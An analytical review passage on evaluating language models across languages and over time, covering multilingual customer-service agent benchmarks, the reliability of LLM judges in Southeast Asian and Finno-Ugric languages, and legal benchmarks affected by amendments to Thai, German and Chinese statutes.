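Votes can also favour pleasant conversation over reliable work. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models on dialogue games that require following rules over several turns. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra ranked third in English on the games and 91st on Arena. A company that relies on votes could miss a good model for filling in forms, and the games could mislead a company that wants a chatbot people enjoy using. Finding out what happens when people act on a model's answers takes a trial with real users.

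## Customer service in Southeast Asian and Finno-Ugric languages: reliability and automated grading

Trials with real users are slow and expensive, so researchers also test models on simulated users. Customer service suits simulation because the customer wants something definite, such as a refund or a working phone line, and the company's records show afterwards whether the agent did the right thing.

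### How a simulated task runs

*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) adapts τ²-Bench, an English test of this kind, to Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin Chinese. It has 278 tasks, with 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 114 for a phone company. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

In each task, one language model plays the customer, following a script that gives it a goal and a personality. The model under test plays the company's agent. It has tools for looking up and changing records in a database, and a document with the company's rules. When the two finish exchanging messages, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. For some tasks, GPT-4.1 also checks what the agent did. The agent gets credit for a task only if everything is right.

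In one airline task, the agent must refuse to cancel a customer's booking because the rules do not allow it, even though she insists that someone told her she did not need insurance.

### Moving the tasks out of English in stages

Nguyen and colleagues translated one part at a time so that they could tell which part caused any drop in the score.

| Stage | What is in the local language | Average success on one attempt |
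|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (the English original) | 0.62 |
| 2 | The conversation | 0.61 |
| 3 | The descriptions of the tools | 0.55 |
| 4 | The conversation, tools, rules and database text | 0.51 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did the translation and left order numbers and tool names unchanged. When an agent enters a Thai value into a tool, the program converts it to the English original, runs the tool and converts the result back to Thai. The final records can therefore be compared across languages.

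The drop to 0.55 at the third stage probably doesn't reflect worse performance, because that figure averages two models instead of three. The missing one appears to be Kimi, the strongest. Kimi scored 0.78 with translated tool descriptions, slightly higher than in English, so including it should have raised the average. The other two models scored 0.66 and 0.45 in English, which also averages about 0.55. Translating only the conversation or only the tool descriptions therefore reduced success very little. The real drop came at the fourth stage, when the rules and records were also in the local language. Success there was 0.58 in Chinese, 0.52 in Vietnamese, 0.51 in Indonesian and Filipino, and 0.45 in Thai.

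The agents' mistakes fit this interpretation. An LLM judge that classified them at the fourth stage counted about six missed actions and six broken rules per 100 agent messages, but fewer than one wrong tool input. A Thai company could expect roughly the English score if it keeps its manuals in English, but a much lower one if it keeps them in Thai.

Translation errors may account for some of the loss. Native speakers reviewed 1,004 translated passages and found only four errors serious enough to change an outcome, such as "gift card" translated as "credit card". However, an automatic check found that 2,849 of 14,890 product names in the translated orders did not match the shop's translated catalogue, so an agent could see two names for one product. Nguyen and colleagues later corrected the names, but their published scores come from the uncorrected version. All three models did worst on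 the shop's tasks at the fourth stage. The mismatches are probably not the main cause, because Qwen3 solved 29% of the shop's tasks in Vietnamese, which had the most mismatches (820), and 26% in Filipino, which had the fewest (140).

The judge found that the simulated customers also made serious mistakes, such as contradicting their instructions, in 21% of the English conversations and in 23% to 31% of the conversations at the fourth stage. An agent can fail because its customer misled it, so the lower scores partly measure how well Qwen3, which played every customer, works in Thai or Filipino.

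### Succeeding once and succeeding three times in a row

A company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time, and a success rate based on one attempt per task may not show how often it will. Suppose two systems each solve 80% of tasks. System A always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 20, while System B has an 80% chance on every task. If each system attempts every task three times, A succeeds all three times on 80% of the tasks and B on about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A is also easier to manage, because staff can learn which requests to handle themselves.

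If p is the chance of solving a particular task, the two rates are

single success = average of p over all tasks

three in a row = average of p³ over all tasks

Nguyen and colleagues estimate both by running every task three times. They measure consistency as the second divided by the first, and call this ratio ρ³. It is 1 for system A and 0.64 for system B.

Real models fall in between. GPT-5-mini solved 69% of the English airline tasks on a single attempt and 54% on all three attempts. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would have solved 33% on all three, so its failures must have been concentrated on particular tasks.

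For a buyer, the share of tasks a model solves three times out of three is more useful than ρ³, because a model can have a high ρ³ and still solve few tasks. At the fourth stage, Qwen3 had the highest average ρ³, at 0.63, and Kimi the lowest, at 0.59. But Kimi solved 61% of tasks on one attempt and Qwen3 only 36%. Kimi would therefore solve roughly 36% of tasks three times out of three (0.61 × 0.59), against roughly 24% for Qwen3.

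The published figures probably overstate how consistent the agents are in use. The agents and simulated customers ran on the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable, and each simulated customer followed the same script three times, whereas real customers ask for the same thing in different words.

### How well English scores predict the other languages

Nguyen and colleagues compared each language with English using the Pearson correlation, which uses scores rather than rankings. Success rates in English correlated with those in the other languages at 0.90 (Vietnamese) to 0.96 (Indonesian). Correlations were lower for ρ³, which measures reliability on repeated attempts, ranging from 0.49 (Thai) to 0.88 (Chinese). Nguyen and colleagues conclude that success in English is a useful rough guide to success in other languages but a poor guide to reliability.

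The lower figures compare English consistency with consistency in the other language, so they do not directly test whether English success predicts repeated success. They also do not cover the three-in-a-row rate. English success would probably predict that rate better than the 0.49 figure suggests, because the rate depends partly on single success, which carries over well between languages.

All these correlations rest on nine data points, one for each combination of three models and three businesses. With so few, the true correlation behind an observed 0.49 could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9, and the one behind an observed 0.90 could be as low as 0.6. The data therefore don't show that the Thai and Chinese results differ. Each language's score is also an average over the translated stages, including the one where the conversation was still in English, which makes agreement with English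 more likely.

Even with a correlation above 0.90, a buyer can choose the wrong model. On the shop's tasks in English, Qwen3 solved 58% and Kimi 56%, so a buyer would have seen no reason to prefer either. With everything in the local language, Kimi solved 48% and Qwen3 25%.

Testing directly in the target language is affordable. Translating the tasks into all five languages cost about $13, and running the agents on the fully translated version cost about $440. Simulating the customers was the larger expense, at 4,032 GPU-hours over the whole study. Filipino scores correlated with those in the other four languages at 0.94 to 0.99, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest Filipino as a cheap stand-in for the region. They advise companies to check any stand-in against their target language before deployment, which is sensible because the suggestion rests on the same nine points.

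### FilBench and other tests from the region

Ordinary fixed tests for Southeast Asia agree with each other less closely. *FILBENCH* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025) collects tests in Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano covering cultural knowledge, reading, translation and traditional language-processing tasks such as finding names in a text. Of the 27 models tested, GPT-4o scored highest, at just over 72%. Three native speakers answered a sample of 150 questions, and their majority answers on the multiple-choice questions agreed closely with the answer key (0.88 out of 1, corrected for chance).

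Miranda and colleagues compared FilBench's ranking with the rankings from other regional tests, using the models scored on both in each case. Spearman's rho ranged from 0.57 to 0.76. It was highest for SeaExam, a set of exam questions that includes no Philippine language, and lower for Batayan, which is in Filipino. Among open models of known size, the number of parameters had a rho of 0.81 with FilBench. The sets of models differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a buyer could apparently have predicted the FilBench ranking at least as well from model size as from another regional test.

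None of this compares FilBench scores with performance in deployment, and the overall ranking could mislead a company that wants a chatbot to write Filipino. GPT-4o mini came last of the 27 models overall but fifth on translation, the only part of FilBench that requires more than a short answer. Translation scores also partly measure how well a model follows the required format. GPT-4o wrote too much in 47 of 100 failed translations, and this was the main reason they failed. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's score on one set of sentences rose from 12 to 52.

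### Grading dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

Records can show that a refund went through, but not whether the agent's messages made sense or sounded natural. Companies increasingly use an LLM to judge the messages, because people who can grade thousands of conversations in Estonian are hard to find. The LLM judge needs to be good at the language too.

Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, tested how consistently an LLM judge grades Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, three related, morphologically rich languages. They did the work at Zendesk, a customer-service software company. Six models wrote customer-service dialogues in each language from the same templates, which covered over 40 industries and 20 types of problem. GPT-5-mini graded 100 dialogues per model and language for grammar, readability, fluency and coherence,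 and tried to infer the template's settings from each dialogue. Because the instructions were the same in every language, Chung and Freienthal reasoned that a sound judge should rank the six models in much the same order in all three.

Rankings were similar across languages for grammar, readability and fluency. Chung and Freienthal's introduction reports a Kendall's tau of at least 0.76 between languages, though other parts of the paper give the minimum as 0.70 and 0.62. For coherence, they report a tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, so the ranking in one language did not predict the ranking in the other. They conclude that companies can use a judge's grammar grades across languages but must recalibrate its coherence grades for each language.

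The average coherence scores in the same paper do not support this. In all three languages, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 lead, within 0.02 points of each other. Llama 3.3 and Mixtral follow in that order, and Command-R and the smallest Llama model come last. Between any two languages, at most one of the 15 pairs of models changes order, which would give a tau of 0.8 or more. The reported values may come from a different way of ranking the models, but the breakdown in coherence grades is unproven until someone reconciles those values with the averages.

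The judge's accuracy in recovering the template settings did vary a lot between languages. On GPT-4.1 mini's dialogues it was 0.62 in Estonian, the highest of the six models, but 0.34 in Finnish. On Claude's dialogues it was 0.36 in Finnish and 0.75 in Hungarian. About six of the 15 pairs of models change order between any two languages.

That may not be the judge's fault. The instructions were the same in every language, but each model wrote new dialogues in each one, and Claude may have followed its instructions better in Hungarian. As evidence that the content was comparable, Chung and Freienthal point out that each model's dialogues were about equally similar to one another in meaning in all three languages (0.89 to 0.94). But this measures how much a model repeats itself, which could be the same in two languages even if the model followed instructions in only one.

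Three native speakers marked 100 Estonian dialogues and called 84% of them coherent. They complained that customers' names changed partway through and that the text read as if an upper-intermediate learner had written it. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency. Nobody marked the Finnish or Hungarian dialogues, so the study can show that the judge's rankings differ between languages but not which rankings are right.

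### The same answers in two languages

Giving a judge the same texts in different languages separates the judge's behaviour from differences in how the texts were written. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used 419 pairs of answers for which the better answer was already known. A model translated each pair into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, with instructions to keep every mistake. Four judges then picked the better answer in each version. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of their verdicts on the translated pairs differed from their verdicts on the English ones, and every judge was most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese, and that of the best judge, from DeepSeek, from 90.5% to 87.8%.

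Not all of those changed verdicts are due to language. In English, swapping the order of the two answers changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku's verdicts and 9.3% of DeepSeek's, so translating the answers changed about as many verdicts as reordering them. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of a language effect, although translation errors may have contributed. The effect is probably larger in languages such as Estonian, which have far less text than Chinese.

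*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested four open models as judges in 27 languages, 18 of them African languages with very little text. The models graded translations, summaries, answers and mathematical solutions under nine styles of prompt, producing over a million scores. People had written most of the texts, so a good judge should have rated them highly in every language. The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores and the style of prompt for 1.2%. The best style also depended on the judge. When grading translations, the judges agreed moderately on which styles produced the highest scores in well-resourced languages (rho = 0.46), but hardly agreed in the languages with the least text (rho = 0.04).

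This seems to contradict Chung and Freienthal, who compared six judges on the Finnish dialogues and found almost identical results. The two studies used different judges and texts, so both findings could hold. For a new language, it is safer to assume that the choice of judge matters.

Writing a judge's instructions in the language of the text, as is often advised, affects models differently. It raised the scores given by Google's Gemma by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale, but lowered those given by Cohere's Aya Expanse by 0.32, and by 2.16 in Yoruba. Gemma also agreed best with human ratings under translated instructions, and Aya worst. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) found that English instructions worked better for Llama-based judges trained for Spanish and Basque. Scores from judges trained with English marking criteria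 had a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained with translated criteria. The two studies suggest trying both versions with the chosen judge.

Zubiaga and colleagues also found that training a small judge on graded examples can make up for its size. Training on examples in English, Spanish and Basque raised the small models' average correlation with the reference scores on Basque answers from 0.57 to 0.77. But GPT-4o had written those test answers to deserve particular marks, and the training examples were produced in a similar way, so the gain partly reflects learning GPT-4o's standard for a good answer. On answers that people had graded, large models without extra training did better. A company without graded examples of the kind of conversation it handles should therefore start with a large general model.

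### Checks before trusting a judge in a new language

Researchers often skip these checks in the languages that need them most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual settings or for low-resource languages. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or gold answers in at least one language, and eight made no check. Three of those eight graded text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Another paper built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. In 15 of the 33 papers, all the judges came from a single model family, which makes that family's biases harder to notice.

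The survey's main recommendation is to compare the judge's grades with human grades in every language where it will be used, at least on a small sample. Chung and Freienthal describe a process in which a company first uses simple automatic measures, such as variety of vocabulary, to confirm that the texts are comparable across languages. Experts then grade about 100 texts in the target language, and the company compares the judge's ranking of the models with the experts' ranking. If the two agree poorly, the company adjusts the judge before using it.

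A hundred texts are too few for the ranking step. Dividing them among six models leaves about 17 each, and if 84% are coherent, the margin of error on each model's score is about plus or minus 17 points. Even the experts' own ranking would be mostly due to chance. It would be better to use the sample to measure how often the judge and the experts agree on individual texts, and compare that with how often the experts agree with one another. If Estonian speakers agree with each other at only 0.39, a judge that agrees with them at 0.35 does nearly as well as another person would.

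A judge can also rank models correctly when it agrees only modestly with people on individual texts. Mehrabi and colleagues compared their judges with human ratings of 12,565 machine translations, nearly all involving African languages, and found correlations of 0.22 to 0.46. Random mistakes largely cancel out when a company averages hundreds of texts per model, but consistent bias does not. The survey cites work in which GPT-4 scored texts higher than human graders did when those graders disagreed, especially in languages with less text or a non-Latin script. A company that requires a minimum score should therefore check whether its judge is too generous, as well as whether the judge picks the same winner as the experts.

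The survey also advises keeping conventional measures such as chrF alongside the judge where reference texts exist, because they can catch answers in the wrong variety of a language. Such measures would have helped with the Crimean Tatar explanations that mixed in Turkish. The survey also recommends recording who the human graders were and how well they knew the language and the subject, since a fluent speaker who knows nothing about phone contracts may miss a wrong answer about them.

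Yin's test needs no human graders once the translations are done, so a company can run it first. It gives the automated judge the same pairs of answers in English and in the target language, with each pair in both orders. If the judge's verdicts often change, the company can reject it without asking experts to check it. Consistent verdicts may still be wrong in both languages, so the company still needs to compare them with human grades. Much of the grading in customer service doesn't need a judge, because the company's records already show whether the agent changed the right booking.

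## Thai law: what happens to a test when statutes are amended

When a parliament amends a statute, a gold answer in a legal test can become wrong even though the test has not changed. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared the statute sections cited in 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the text in force on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited section had changed or disappeared since the ruling. The share was 67.1% in the Supreme Court, 62.4% in the Constitutional Court, 42.6% in the administrative courts and 23.3% in the appeal court for specialised cases.

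These figures make the law look less stable from year to year than it is. The Supreme Court decisions go back to 1935, and a decision counts as affected if even one section it cites has changed. Among the cases the researchers later chose for their test, 71% cite at least one changed section, but about 65% of the individual citations are still current. Even so, half of the Supreme Court's cases from the 2010s had a cited section rewritten within five years. More than half of the 1,031 acts the Thai parliament has passed since 2002 amend or repeal an earlier one.

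Few test makers track amendments to the statutes their tests rely on. Akarajaradwong and colleagues looked at 53 legal tests from 19 jurisdictions. In 44 of them the gold answers cite statutes at least some of the time, but only ten give a date for every question and nine record which version of the law the answer relies on. The researchers conclude that none of the 53 grades a model on which version of the law it applies, but a German and a Chinese test on their list do, and both are discussed below.

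NitiBench, an earlier test by the same researchers, is also partly out of date. Its 3,729 questions on the Civil and Commercial Code are based on the statutes as they stood in 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of its citations were outdated, including the one for the minimum age of marriage, which changed with the 2025 marriage equality act. A companion set on tax has no outdated citations, because the researchers used only recent rulings that match the current Revenue Code. That left only 50 questions, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

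### A sister's claim

NitiBench+, the successor to that test, has 1,670 dated cases from three Thai high courts, in 17 areas of law. For every section the court relied on, it includes both the text in force when the court decided and the text in force now.

One case concerns a woman who had paid into the Social Security Fund as a voluntary member. She died with no husband, children or living parents, and she had named no beneficiary. Her sister claimed the old-age lump sum. The Central Labour Court held that the money was part of the estate and that the sister could inherit it. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against the sister, because the Social Security Act's list of relatives who could receive the lump sum did not include sisters.

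In 2015 an amendment added a paragraph that gives the money first to full siblings when none of the listed relatives is alive. A model given the section as it stood in 2014 answers that the sister gets nothing, which matches the court's decision. Given today's text, the same model answers that the money goes to her first. That answer follows correctly from the current section but is wrong for this case.

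### Five ways of running the test

The researchers ran 13 open models on all the cases, three times each, in five settings:

- From memory: the model gets the question and the date of the decision.
- Sections supplied, current text: the model also gets the sections the court relied on, as they read now.
- Sections supplied, text in force: the same sections, as they read on the day of the decision.
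- Search, current text: the model gets a search tool for Thai statutes as they read now.
- Search, text in force: the search tool returns only texts that were valid on the day of the decision.

The model never chooses the version. In the last setting, the program filters the results by date, so any difference between the two search settings comes from the text the tool returns.

Three LLM judges grade each answer from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar examination's marking scheme, and the median is the final grade. An answer with the wrong verdict gets at most 4 points. An answer with the right verdict gets 0 or 1 if its reasoning is unusable, 7 or 8 if it is good, and 9 or 10 if it is very good.

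A separate citation score, F1, compares the sections a model cites with those the court relied on:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's citations that the court also relied on, and recall is the share of the sections the court relied on that the model cited. If the court relied on three sections and the model cites four, two of them correct, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. The score counts a citation as correct when the section matches, regardless of which version of the section the model cites.

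### What the wrong version costs

Giving the models the statute sections isolates the effect of the version, because they don't have to find the sections themselves. The table shows the average number of points, out of 10, that the models lost when they worked with the current text instead of the text in force.

| Cases | Number | Loss with sections supplied | Loss with search |
|---|---|---|---|
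| Law unchanged | 487 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Law amended | 759 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Law repealed | 424 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

The cases where the law had not changed are the control, since both versions of the prompt contain the same text, and the difference in their scores is practically zero. Scores fall most for repealed law because the current statute book no longer contains those sections. The losses are modest on a 10-point scale, but the models averaged only 3.5 points even with the right text, so a loss of 0.79 is more than a fifth of a typical score.

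The average loss on amended law combines two very different groups of cases. In 428 of the 759 cases, the amendment changed the rule that decided the question, and using the current text lowered the score by 0.45 points. In the other 331, the amendment changed only the wording, and the score did not fall. For example, the Civil and Commercial Code used to divide marital property equally between "the man and the woman" and now divides it between the spouses, so a court asked whether to split two plots of land in half would give the same answer under either text. By contrast, a bankruptcy provision used to protect honest buyers against "the two preceding sections" and now protects them against only one of them, which removes the protection the buyer's case depended on.

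The researchers checked whether the size of an edit predicts its cost. They compared the sets of three-character sequences in the two texts:

d = 1 − (sequences found in both texts) / (sequences found in either text)

Identical texts have a distance of 0 and texts with nothing in common a distance of 1. Wording changes cost almost nothing whether they were small or large, while rule changes cost 0.21 points when the edit was small and 0.54 when it was large. A test maker therefore can't find the dangerous amendments by looking for the longest ones, and someone has to read them. (The paper describes this sorting once as manual and once as the work of the LLM judge, so it is unclear how much of it people did.)

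A test maker who scored only citations would have missed the damage from amendments. Where the rule had changed, citation F1 fell by only 0.04 while the grade fell by 0.45, because the models still cited the right section but misapplied its new content. Repeals do lower F1, because a model can't cite a section from a statute book that no longer contains it. Over all the cases, F1 averaged about 0.63 with the current text and 0.74 with the text in force, and nearly all of that gap must come from repealed sections.

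Verdicts changed less than the sister's case suggests. On amended law, the models agreed with the court in 59.2% of answers when given the text in force at the time and 57.6% when given the current text. On repealed law, agreement was 58.4% and 53.9%. Most of the lost points came from weaker reasoning in answers whose verdict was right with either text, so a test that marks only the yes-or-no verdict would show little of the effect.

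Using the wrong version of the law also barely changed the models' ranking. When the models were given the sections, the only reversal was between two that scored 2.71 and 2.70 with the text in force, and two others that had been 0.05 apart tied. With the search tool, two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places. The stronger models lost more points because they relied more on the text they were shown. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta and the best of the 13, lost 1.35 points on repealed law, while OpenThaiGPT, one of the weakest, lost 0.48. This narrowed the gaps between the models, whose scores range from under 2 points to almost 6, but left their order nearly unchanged.

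### Past cases and today's questions

All of these results concern disputes that courts have already decided. A lawyer handling an accident from 2022 needs the law of 2022, so being able to find old law is useful. But most people who ask an assistant about Thai law want to know what they may do now, and they need the current text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues rightly advise against searching only current law "for a dispute rooted in a past event", but their experiment doesn't show that an assistant should search old law by default. A NitiBench+ score cleanly measures performance on today's questions only where the law has not changed.

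A test can also mark correct answers about current law as wrong. If a test maker removes the date from the sister's case but keeps the 2014 gold answer, a model that correctly applies the current act and answers that she can claim the money will be marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) describes the same problem in tests of general knowledge. Researchers still widely use older tests such as Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, which have not been systematically updated. Some tests also supply a passage with each question, and an outdated passage can steer a model towards the old answer.

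The effect on a ranking depends on how much of the test is out of date. If each question rests on one citation and 2.3% of citations are out of date, as in the original NitiBench, a model that always follows current law loses at most 2.3 points to one that always follows the old law. That could reverse the order of two models a point or two apart, but not ten points apart. The problem would be much larger in a test that turned several decades of Supreme Court decisions into undated questions.

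### Amendments in German law

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests language models on changes to six German statutes. A language model wrote 697 questions about the changes, and two senior law students and a lawyer accepted 312 of them. In 115 of these, the right answer depends on an amendment made after the tested models' training data ended, and in the other 197 it depends on a version that is no longer in force.

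One question about newer law concerns a tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024, the objection had to be a signed letter, so a model that relies on older training data tells the tenant that the email is invalid. One question about older law concerns a police officer who orders a blood sample from a drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge is available. This was unlawful until August 2017.

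The models answered from memory, with web search, or with retrieval that extracts the date from the question and returns only provisions valid on that date. Two versions of the retrieval did about equally well. For questions about a single provision, the table gives the percentage of answers whose legal conclusion an LLM judge marked fully correct.

| Right answer depends on | Model | From memory | Web search | Retrieval by date |
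|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new version | GPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 |
| The new version | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 83–87 |
| The old version | GPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 |
| The old version | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 79–81 |
| The old version | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 40 | 44–50 |

Even these low scores from memory overstate the models' ability, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and guessing would get about half of those right. On the questions about recent amendments, neither model gave any answer from memory with fully correct reasoning.

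Web search also changes the ranking of the models, which Prior and colleagues don't discuss. On the old versions, GPT-5.2 beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 14 points from memory but loses to it by 17 with web search. The same reversal occurs between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the new versions. Most fixed tests allow no outside sources, while a legal assistant normally has a search tool, so a law firm that chose between either pair by memory score would have picked the model that does worse with web search.

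Some of the reversal comes from the prompt, which instructed the models to rely only on supplied legal texts and to decline if the information was insufficient. The memory setting included no legal texts, so a model that followed the instruction more faithfully would have scored lower. Claude Opus declined 25 of the 113 questions and GPT-5.2 declined only one.

Web search was also much less reliable for old law. Answers that needed a version of a statute from before October 2014 scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than answers that needed a more recent one. General search engines apparently tend to return the current version, which is what the tenant needs but misleads the lawyer in the 2017 blood-sample case.

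### Choosing the version from the facts

NitiBench+ gives the model the right date and, in the best setting, the right text. A lawyer also has to work out which date matters. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested this step on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several separate statutes in 2021, but an older law can still govern a dispute about events from before that year. A model gets the facts and the plaintiff's claims and must name the provisions that apply, in the right version. Its score for a case is

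score = (provisions named in the right version) / (provisions named by the model, the court or both)

If the court applied two articles of the old Contract Law, and the model cites one correctly but cites the Civil Code's version of the other, the model scores 0.5.

All nine models scored at least 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. Applying the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed accounted for 69% to 94% of each model's errors, weighted by case. Ignorance of the old law doesn't explain these errors. When Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, the models answered correctly at least 88% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the transitional rules.

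Adding a sentence to the instructions that told models to consider when events happened and whether a law applies retroactively raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.24 to 0.42, and raised the score of the 80-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen3 from 0.03 to 0.39. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 0.01 to 0.11. Newer models do better without the reminder, but they still score lower on old-law cases than on new-law cases. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 0.33 and 0.41 on old-law cases when it reasoned before answering, and between 0.68 and 0.74 on new-law cases.

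Scores on general tests were only weakly correlated with performance on the old-law cases. Across 13 configurations of seven models, the rank correlation was 0.15 with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.16 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Across ten configurations, it was 0.19 with a programming test. When models were given a fuller reminder that also summarised the transitional rules, the three correlations rose to 0.46, 0.58 and 0.76. General ability seems to help once a model has a reason to check the date. These samples are small, and several of the configurations are the same model at different reasoning settings.

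Models also rank differently on the two halves of the Chinese test. Of the nine tested, GPT-5.4 came first on old-law cases and last on new-law cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 came last on old-law cases and second on new-law cases. The rank correlation between the halves, calculated from the published scores, is −0.43, though with only nine models this could be chance. A likely reason is that a model that tends to apply the newest law does better on new-law cases and worse on old-law ones. The researchers chose the even split between the two, but a consumer advice line would meet far more new-law questions and a firm that handles long-running disputes would meet more old-law ones, so each should look at the half that resembles its own work.

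*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), a Korean study, supports the same conclusion. It gave models a judgment and a description of a later legal change, then asked in four-option questions when a court could have reached that judgment. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly when the judgment followed the new rule and 5% when it followed the old one. With slightly more reasoning, it got 75% and 43%. Only eight of the 100 questions involve an amended statute, and the rest concern constitutional rulings and changes of precedent.

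Models don't always favour the newest law. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could recite Chinese statutes as they stood in different years between 2000 and 2025. Every model did best on versions from around 2021 and 2022, close to the end of its training data, and worse on older and newer ones. Models that seem to favour new law may therefore be favouring the law that was current when their training data ended. That would explain the failures on the Chinese old-law cases as well as the German tenant's email.

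### The Thai leaderboard

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also rank 33 models, including the main commercial ones, on 500 cases they keep unpublished. All the models work with the law in force on the day of the decision. The ranking uses the search setting, which is closest to how a legal assistant works. The table gives some results as of 13 November 2026.

| Rank | Model | From memory | With search | Sections supplied | Cost per case with search |
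|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | $1.16 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.64 | 7.68 | 7.62 | $0.77 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.19 | 7.55 | 7.89 | $1.74 |
| 6 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 | $0.13 |
| 8 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 | $0.02 |
| 10 | GPT-6.1 Terra | 5.36 | 6.14 | 6.21 | $0.09 |
| 12 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.79 | 5.97 | 6.67 | $0.20 |
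| 14 | Qwen3.8 27B | 3.18 | 5.48 | 6.04 | $0.24 |
| 16 | OpenThai 2.0 27B | 2.96 | 5.10 | 5.85 | $0.25 |
| 33 | OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.92 | $0.01 |

As in the German study, the ranking of models changes when they can look up the law. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open model, scores 1.57 points lower than GPT-6.1 Terra without the search tool and 0.25 points higher with it. The strongest models gain the least from searching because they have already memorized so much Thai law. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections without any tool, and all of them exist, whereas 53% of the sections cited by Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model from Nvidia, do not.

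The order of the top models is uncertain, partly because the commercial models answered each question only once. When the researchers ran their 13 open models on two comparable sets of about 500 cases, a model's two scores differed by up to 0.16 points. The models ranked third to fifth are within 0.02 of each other. Claude Fable 5.1 leads in nine of the 17 areas of law, but each area's score is based on about 30 cases, too few to separate models with similar scores.

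The results may also slightly favour Claude, because Claude Opus 5 helped select the cases, Claude Fable 5 turned the decisions into questions, and a Claude model is one of the three judges. The effect is limited because the gold answers are the courts' own words and the middle of the three grades counts. The researchers also have a commercial interest in their advice to search the law by date. Two of the three work for VISAI, which sells a Thai legal search platform by subscription, according to CodeX TechIndex's *FourCorners by VISAI*, and the test's dated statutes come from the database that the three describe in *FourCorners*. Outsiders can't repeat the search results, because the search service and the full database are not public. They can repeat the experiment with supplied sections on 498 published cases, which come with both versions of each section.

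### Does a general index pick the right model for Thai law?

Thirteen of the 33 models also have a score on Artificial Analysis's overall index, which combines tests of coding, agent tasks and knowledge. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the index's ranking of these 13 with their own Thai law ranking and found a rank correlation (Spearman's rho) of 0.67. Epoch AI found about the same correlation (0.68) between ordinary tests in different categories, so the Thai law ranking matches the general index about as closely as rankings from different kinds of test usually match each other.

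Among the eight models that the index ranks highest, the correlation was only 0.19. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks sixth on the index but first on Thai law, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks third on the index but eighth on Thai law. The overall agreement therefore comes mostly from the index separating strong models from weak ones. That separation also has exceptions, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks ninth on the index but fifth on Thai law. A buyer who chose Sonnet 5.5 for its third place would have paid about eight times as much per case as for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and got a slightly lower score.

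Eight models are too few to establish the paper's conclusion that a general index gives a buyer the right tier but ranks models within that tier no better than chance. A correlation of 0.19 among eight models is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8, and a correlation of 0.67 among 13 models with one from about 0.2 to 0.9. The comparison also leaves out three of the five best models on the Thai leaderboard, because the researchers added them after collecting the index scores.

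The Claude models also ran under different settings in the two rankings. Artificial Analysis let them reason at length before answering, and the Thai leaderboard did not. This could explain Sonnet's fall, but it is unlikely to explain Fable 5.1's rise from sixth to first, since the Thai leaderboard's setting was the less favourable one.

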